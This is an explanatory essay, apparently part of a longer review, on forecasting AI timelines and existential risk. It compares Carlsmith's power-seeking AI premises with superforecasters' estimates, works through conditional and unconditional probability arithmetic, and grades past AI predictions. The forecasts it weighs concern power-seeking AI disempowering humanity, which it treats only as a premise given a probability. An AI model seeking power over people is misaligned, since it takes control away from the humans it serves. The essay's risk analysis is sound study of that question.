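Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later asked 21 of them to assess the same premises. They worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and gave final forecasts in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith compares their medians with his original numbers.

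| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, as stated | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters expected APS systems sooner than Carlsmith did, but their estimate of the overall risk was a fifth of his. Through the fourth premise, the estimates nearly agree. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's numbers imply 14%. They disagree much more about whether such damage would lead to an existential catastrophe, which he gives a 38% chance and they give 2%. Part of this difference is about values, because the sixth premise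 concerns how bad it would be for humanity to lose power to AI. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

The superforecasters also gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070, half the probability they gave APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but leaves open whether they differ enough to explain the gap. If every AGI would also be an APS system, the forecasts imply at least a 40% chance that by 2070 people could build APS systems but had not built AGI.

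Superforecasters' answers also varied with what they were asked to forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and follow-up survey. Using a superforecaster's AGI date to estimate the probability of Carlsmith's first premise would therefore greatly understate how likely superforecasters think that premise is.

Carlsmith changed his estimate only somewhat in response. He found the written arguments mostly unpersuasive, was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions, and had already assumed that many thoughtful people would consider the risk lower than he did.

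### Does multiplying six numbers make the answer too low?

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all objected to the form of the argument. Critics call the problem the multi-stage fallacy. Dividing an event into many steps and giving each a moderate probability produces a low overall probability, even if the event is quite likely.

One cause is that people fail to take the earlier premises fully into account. Suppose that safe AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to build. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth premises each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each premise has a 45% chance, and multiplying them gives

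0.45³ ≈ 9%

But the real chance that all three are true is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 26%

If the third premise is true, that is evidence that the problem is hard, so a careful forecaster would raise the probability of the fourth to 72% and of the fifth to 79%. Someone who considers each premise from scratch won't raise these probabilities enough.

People may also dislike giving very high probabilities. If an argument has ten premises that are almost certainly true, and a cautious person gives each 99%, multiplying them gives only about 90% for the whole argument.

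Lifland's version of the objection concerned framing. He compared the problem to a board game, in which a good player looks for positions that are nearly sure to win. For AI, that would mean a position in which no company or government will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. If ten developers could each deploy one, and each independently has a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrain is only 35%. Readers can easily overlook this if they picture one system and ask whether it will cause a disaster. Soares similarly argued that it is survival that requires many things to go right.

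Carlsmith had raised most of these problems himself in the report. He replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do need many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak evidence, as he admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He told Lifland that the report could put more emphasis on the need for a stable, safe state. But he thought estimating the overall chance of a good future was too broad for the project, because it would also mean forecasting human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI.

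Some reviewers' answers do suggest a bias. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers multiplied to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' stated 1% is about five times the product of their medians, although a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Kokotajlo stated 65%, well above his product of 44%, and gave the multi-stage problem as a reason.

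The timing premise is less exposed to this problem than the others because it comes first, so a forecaster has no earlier premises to take into account. Raising Kokotajlo's timing estimate to 100% would bring the product of his premises to only 57%, so at least part of the gap between 44% and 65% must come from the later premises or from catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

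## How does a timeline enter a conditional and an unconditional estimate of risk?

Carlsmith's 5% is an unconditional estimate because it allows for the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Dividing it by 65%, his probability that such systems will be feasible by then, gives a conditional estimate of about 8%, the risk if they do become feasible by that date. The conditional estimate still depends on timelines unless AI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived.

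### The formula

Let p(t) be the probability that the AI in question arrives in year t, and r(t) the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives in that year. The unconditional risk from AI that arrives by year T is

U(T) = Σ p(t) × r(t), summed over every year t up to T

The chance that the AI arrives by T at all is F(T), the sum of p(t) over the same years. The conditional risk is

C(T) = U(T) / F(T)

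C(T) is therefore an average of the yearly risks, with more weight on the years in which the forecaster thinks arrival is more likely.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree on how dangerous human-level AI would be if it arrived in a given period, but they disagree about when it will arrive.

| AI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Ana's chance of arrival | Ben's chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
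| Before 2030 | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| 2030–45 | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Later, up to 2100 | 5% | 8% | 40% |

Their unconditional estimates are

Ana: 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 15.4%

Ben: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 5.5%

Ana gives AI a 98% chance of arriving by 2100 and Ben gives it 70%, so the conditional estimates are

Ana: 15.4% / 0.98 ≈ 15.7%

Ben: 5.5% / 0.70 ≈ 7.9%

Ana's unconditional estimate is 2.8 times Ben's, and her conditional estimate is still twice his. The division corrects for the 30% chance Ben gives to the AI not arriving this century, but not for his belief that it will probably come after 2045, when both of them think it would be safer. Someone who saw only the two conditional figures might wrongly conclude that Ana and Ben disagree about how hard AI is to control.

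Conditional and unconditional estimates also depend on the deadline. Ben's conditional risk is 20% for AI that arrives before 2030, 11.7% by 2045 and 7.9% by 2100. His unconditional risk rises over the same deadlines, from 1% to 3.5% to 5.5%. Conditional estimates with different deadlines are therefore not comparable, even if they come from the same person.

### Is earlier arrival more dangerous?

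The main reason to think so is that people would have less time to prepare. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers relied on this reasoning, but Soares feared there would be too little time, while Aschenbrenner expected there would be enough. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because policy and society have less time to adapt. An early date is also evidence that progress was fast in the period leading up to it. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, AI will probably have sped up its own development, and dangerous systems might follow harmless ones within months.

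But a late arrival also carries risks. The longer researchers take to find a method that works, the more computing power will be available when they find it, so the first system could run in more copies and improve faster. AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's language models, which researchers have studied for years, whereas a later system might use an unfamiliar design. More companies and governments might also be able to build it by then, and all of them would have to show restraint.

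Forecasters on a Metaculus question opened in 2022 have estimated how the danger from AGI varies with its arrival date. They have put the risk at 28% for AGI that arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for 2060–99. The estimated risk falls by nearly half and then levels off. These numbers are weak evidence, because forecasters have little to gain from being right about an existential catastrophe.

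Delay could also leave humanity exposed for longer to pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. This doesn't affect r(t), which covers only catastrophes caused by AI, but it matters when deciding whether a delay would be good. LEAP's experts don't seem to expect AI to reduce these other dangers much. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. Under slow progress, the AI figure was 2%, and AI made up roughly 30% of the total, which implies a total of about 7%. The risk from other causes is therefore about 5% in both scenarios, though this comparison is rough because it combines separate medians.

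Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, and found them divided. The case that earlier arrival is riskier seems stronger, since extra time helps with almost every proposed safeguard, but nobody knows how steeply the risk falls as arrival gets later. The next table keeps Ana's and Ben's timelines and changes only the risks they share.

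| Risk before 2030 / 2030–45 / later | Ana, unconditional | Ana, conditional | Ben, unconditional | Ben, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 10% / 5% | 15.4% | 15.7% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| 10% / 10% / 10% | 9.8% | 10% | 7.0% | 10% |
| 5% / 10% / 20% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.4% |

Conditioning removes the timeline's effect on the risk estimate only in the middle row. In the bottom row, Ben's estimate is higher on both measures, even though he thinks the AI may well not arrive this century.

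### Converting a conditional date

Dates, like risks, can be conditional. LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute published the conditional probabilities, which can be multiplied by 0.8 to get the unconditional ones.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
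| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

This is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so a straight line between them puts the median in 2057 or 2058. The same step also moves the superforecasters' date later than 2047. A forecaster who gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 would have no unconditional median this century.

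The result is only approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the panelist who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' unconditional probabilities for 2050 are 30%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 30%. An exact conversion multiplies each person's answers first and then takes the median.

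Readers could make the same mistake with another LEAP result. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. That corresponds to an unconditional chance of about 31% by 2035, not 50%.

### Conditions that readers overlook

LEAP's condition is easy to see, but readers often forget the conditions on other forecasts when they quote a date. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume no major disruption to science when they forecast HLMI. Cotra's model left out wars and deliberate slowdowns. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development, which is the event their forecast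 leaves out. This is a sensible way to write a warning, but it means 2027 is not simply their prediction of what will happen.

If A is arrival by some date and N is the absence of a slowdown, the unconditional probability is

P(A) = P(N) × P(A | N) + P(not N) × P(A | not N)

Suppose someone gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The unconditional chance is then

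0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 47.5%

and "more likely than not" is no longer true.

Experts see government intervention as a real possibility. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. Restricting a release also would not necessarily slow development, since a company could still build an SAR and use it internally.

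The more serious error is combining a date and a risk estimate that rest on different assumptions. Some LEAP panelists expected few deaths from AI because smaller disasters would first push governments to impose protections. If those protections slow development, the panelists' low risk estimates assume a slowdown that the AI Futures Project's dates exclude. Multiplying that risk by the probability of an SAR in 2027 would include the government response's effect on safety but ignore its effect on the date. A consistent estimate has to calculate the risk separately with and without a slowdown, then weight each result by the probability of that scenario.

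### Open Philanthropy's contest

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy announced an essay contest that asked about timing and risk separately (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). The first question was the probability that AGI is developed by January 2043. The second was the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI, given that AGI is developed by 2070. AGI meant something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. The judges' answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on timing and from about 5% to 50% on risk (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

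Multiplying the two answers does not give the total risk, because their deadlines are 27 years apart. The Future Fund, a now-defunct grantmaker that had run an earlier version of the contest, put AGI by 2043 at 20% and the risk given AGI by 2070 at 15%. Their product, 3%, is a lower limit on the risk from AGI that arrives by 2070, since AGI is more likely by 2070 than by 2043. The second question also set no deadline for the catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070, so a system that first became feasible in 2069 would have only about a year to cause one.

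Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the contest received 135 entries. Five of the six winning essays dealt with risk and one with timing. Schukraft later wrote that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views much. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which he called the best recent challenge to the organisation's views on AI. The tournament asked participants for unconditional estimates of risk. Hadshar reports median estimates of about 2% from superforecasters and 12% from domain experts for the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

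*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry that did not win, includes possible disruptions in its timeline. It splits the first question into ten steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
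| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five steps multiply to 1.1%, and the last five, which cover possible disruptions, multiply to 38%. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had assumed that nothing would interrupt development, as many forecasters do, their estimate would have been nearly three times as high, but still very low. Their conclusion therefore depends mainly on the first five steps.

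Part of the reason is that they defined "developed" strictly, to mean that AGI is already in use at scale by 2043. They think such AGI is fairly likely by 2100. They also assumed that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's median estimate. This assumption makes AGI look very expensive to run, which lowers their probability for the third step. But even if that step were certain, the total probability would rise to only 2.5%.

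Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but reply that they took the earlier steps into account. In a world on its way to AGI, for example, they expect people to build chip factories much faster than today, but also expect more regulation and a greater risk of war. They are right to make these adjustments, which can lower a probability as well as raise it. Whether they adjusted enough is harder to judge. If researchers solved the first two steps well before 2043, AI might help considerably with chips and robots.

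### LEAP's catastrophe question

LEAP's ninth wave made the risk conditional on how fast AI progresses by 2030 and did not mention the arrival of AGI. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
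| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An unconditional figure for 2100 would require a probability for each scenario and a risk estimate for the moderate scenario between the two. The 23% that LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario in 2025 cannot be used as its probability because, as titotal pointed out, it was a predicted share of votes.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% to a similar set of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. If moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, these weights imply a total risk of

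0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × 2% + 0.140 × 10% ≈ 3%

If it is as dangerous as rapid progress, the total is about 7%. The calculation combines one group's weights with another group's risks, so it gives only a rough estimate of what LEAP's conditional answers imply.

### How well can people and AI answer conditional questions?

Researchers can at least check whether conditional answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes testing forecasts against Bayes' rule:

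P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

A catastrophe caused by AGI cannot happen unless AGI arrives, so the unconditional risk equals the chance that AGI arrives times the conditional risk of catastrophe if it does. Someone who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, must put the unconditional risk at 3%. Survey designers could ask respondents for all three numbers and check whether they are consistent.

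The accuracy of conditional forecasts is harder to measure than their consistency. A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition never comes true, and nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute collected conditional forecasts of AI extinction risk from eight superforecasters in a project that ended in 2023, but such forecasts cannot yet show whether people are good at conditional forecasting.

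AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

Simulations avoid the scoring problem because researchers can run the same world many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight games of the strategy game FreeCiv and continued each 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. They asked 24 language models for forecasts, revealed one fact about what happened next, and asked again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged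 the size of the change so badly that, on average, their new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The average squared error was 0.119, equivalent to missing the true probability by about 34 percentage points every time.

This probably understates what AI can do, because Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings available and gave the models only a written summary of each game. The models' forecasts were also poor before they learned the extra fact, so conditional reasoning was not the only problem. The models did better when asked how vaccinating part of the population would change the number of infections in a simulated epidemic. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

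The epidemic question was about the effect of an action, which an ordinary conditional forecast does not measure. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example in which Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion. Its estimate was 62% with a US law pausing frontier training by the end of 2026, and 8% without one. The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its explanation for the higher estimate was that Congress would pass the law so quickly only after a severe shock, which would probably involve such damage, not that a pause would cause disasters.

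FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, now tells its AI to imagine advising someone who is about to make the decision. The company says this works when one person will decide soon, supplies the context and cannot easily reverse the choice. A national pause on AI does not meet those conditions, and the company has not fixed its own example.

Estimates of risk by arrival date have the same weakness. Even if AGI that arrives before 2030 is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe as AGI that arrives after 2045, delaying it would not necessarily cut the risk to a quarter. Worlds with early AGI may also have fiercer competition or weaker regulation, and a delay might leave both in place. For the same reason, LEAP's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress does not measure how much a slowdown would improve safety.

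## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

A risk estimate based on a timeline will be wrong if the timeline is badly wrong, so the forecasters' record matters. Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI by 2050, but people have predicted its arrival since the 1950s, and some of their dates have passed. Researchers and forecasters have also predicted narrower achievements, such as a gold medal in a mathematics competition, many of which AI has now reached.

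### Predictions since 1950

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year to make them comparable. Armstrong used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and the year given a 50% chance if there was one. He did not adjust dates for partial AI or superintelligence, and he had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

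The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, and the 15 that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that predicting AI in about 20 years makes a researcher's work sound relevant but is unlikely to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another explanation, that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

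The saying that AI is "always 20 years away" overstates the evidence. Almost two-thirds of the predictions in the dataset fell outside the 16–25-year range, and Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset is limited.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but this result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a column that apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then compared predictors by profession. AGI researchers were the most likely to predict a date 10 to 25 years ahead, with 54% of their predictions in that range, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

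AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the dataset with 65 predictions, which leaves out duplicates, survey summaries and some entries that the original researchers had collected in a biased way. Removing them left the median predicted date at 2030. All six predictions from before 1980 said AI would arrive in less than 30 years, so all six were wrong. Most of the later predictions are for dates that have not yet come, and a median of 2030 looks more plausible now than it did in 2012.

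The collection probably leans towards early dates, because people who thought AI was imminent had more reason to say so in public, as MIRI points out. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates up to about a decade later. The collection is good evidence that the pioneers of AI were too optimistic, but it can't show whether today's forecasters are.

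### The researchers' milestones

In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a hit song. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their median answers with events up to 2023. The researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still could not beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*. They correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

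According to AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, AI had advanced faster than the surveyed researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. Some of these judgements were subjective, since people can disagree about when a machine first did something "as well as a human".

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the new answers were much less accurate. By the time Alexander checked, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median respondent expected. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. Respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done. They expected it to play poker well enough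 to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. The order in which they expected the milestones correlated only weakly with the actual order, at about 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suggests that respondents, whatever the year, chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable: about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for harder ones, and about fifty for the hardest. If they always did this, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas if they had firm dates in mind and learned nothing new, no date would have moved. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

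If this explanation is right, the 2016 respondents did well largely because the waiting times they usually predict happened to fit the next few years. Their success is therefore a poor reason to trust the same population's dates for HLMI. AI Impacts also found no clear sign that accuracy on near-term milestones predicts accuracy on long-term ones.

Metaculus's volunteers also seem to forecast AI less well than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, in which its forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

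### The 2022 tournament

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Four of those 38 questions were about what AI models could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome that occurred.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
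| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, one could multiply these ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

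If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models produced all four, so the true ratio is much lower, perhaps closer to the ratio for a single question.

Superforecasters and domain experts were both far too optimistic about green technology, so neither group had a general bias against technological change. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

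Individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was related to how worried they were about humanity's long-term survival. Every correlation was close to zero, so the record so far gives no reason to prefer the pessimists' risk estimates or the optimists'. This is a weak test for AI in particular, because the questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy, and someone could be good at forecasting AI but unremarkable on the rest.

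### LEAP's first results

LEAP has collected forecasts since the summer of 2025, and they have again been too cautious. Todd, who is on the panel, compared several of its forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
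| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting errors were on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of experts expected AI to score 90% or more on FrontierMath by 2030, even though *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that OpenAI's o3 had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early. Forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites forecasters who expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022 and mostly considered anything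 above 20% extremely unlikely.

Todd thinks he made two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to add percentage points to scores when he should have multiplied them. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, a similar improvement later will take it from 10% to 20%, but he would expect 12%.

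The forecast of time horizons was less of a failure than it looks, because many panelists were working from an old figure. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists in April 2026 that the record time horizon was 1.5 hours, and METR published the result for Claude Mythos only three days before the survey closed.

A misleading baseline may also explain the error about AI use at work. The institute had shown panelists an estimate that AI assisted 2% of working hours in late 2024. A later version of the same research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who forecast 4% from a baseline of 2% expected use to double in about a year, but a rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is an increase of about 40%. These forecasters may have overestimated the growth of AI use even though they underestimated its level.

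Todd's scorecard covers only a few of LEAP's questions, mostly ones with early answers. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the results support a view he already held. But his choice of questions can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

### Famous mathematics problems

Forecasters did worst on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. In the December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. LEAP's panelists were less sceptical in 2025, but they disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end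 of 2027. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median researcher had expected. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the year's results.

LEAP's forecasts look less bad because its question allowed until 2040. Under squared-error scoring, where zero is perfect, a forecast of 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. The most confident quarter of panelists did very well on this measure, but a panelist could have given 81% by 2040 and still have been astonished to see the event happen by 2026.

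In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why AI is hard to forecast. They argued that people can estimate how long a project will take if it needs only work and money, but not if it needs a new insight. Todd made a similar distinction between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas, and had expected AI to take much longer to get from the first to the second.

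A few people did foresee the result. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But one correct prediction from a prominent optimist is modest evidence, because when many people make bold claims, somebody is likely to be right.

### *AI 2027* and company leaders

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions, so its scenario can be compared with the actual pace of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70–90% from the project's August update.

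The average hides errors in both directions:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario had the leading company reaching it.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
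- The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they published, which contained an error.

Other forecasters shared some of these errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

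The pace can be turned into a date. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the pace, the wait becomes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

which runs from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. At 90% of the pace, the same events would run from spring 2027 to spring 2028. But the calculation assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the same relative speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff, and in February that moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

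*AI 2027*'s authors should have expected a pace below 100%, because their median dates were later than the scenario's. The scenario has been one of the more accurate forecasts of its time. But its authors have so far graded only the part before AI takes over AI research, and the disputed part comes after that.

Company leaders have a better record than their reputation suggests, according to Todd. He says that someone who took their predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher picture. By September, four of the five prominent predictions it had settled were wrong, three of them by company leaders:

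- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of it.

The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The only successful forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

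These assessments are compatible. A prediction that comes true five months late is listed as a failure on the ledger, but Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. The ledger is also designed to include the loudest claims, which are probably bolder than average. We can't tell from either assessment whether human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, which is the leaders' most important forecast. Todd's rule would turn a forecast of two years into one of two to six years, but he derived it from short-range predictions, and nobody knows whether it applies to longer ones.

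### The economy

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now, and they were right. Todd predicted the same in 2025, writing that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

This success is weak evidence about who has the better view of AI. Forecasts of no change usually do well over a year or two, as they did in the tournament, and many people who expect AGI soon also made this forecast. It is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but not against predictions of it for 2035.

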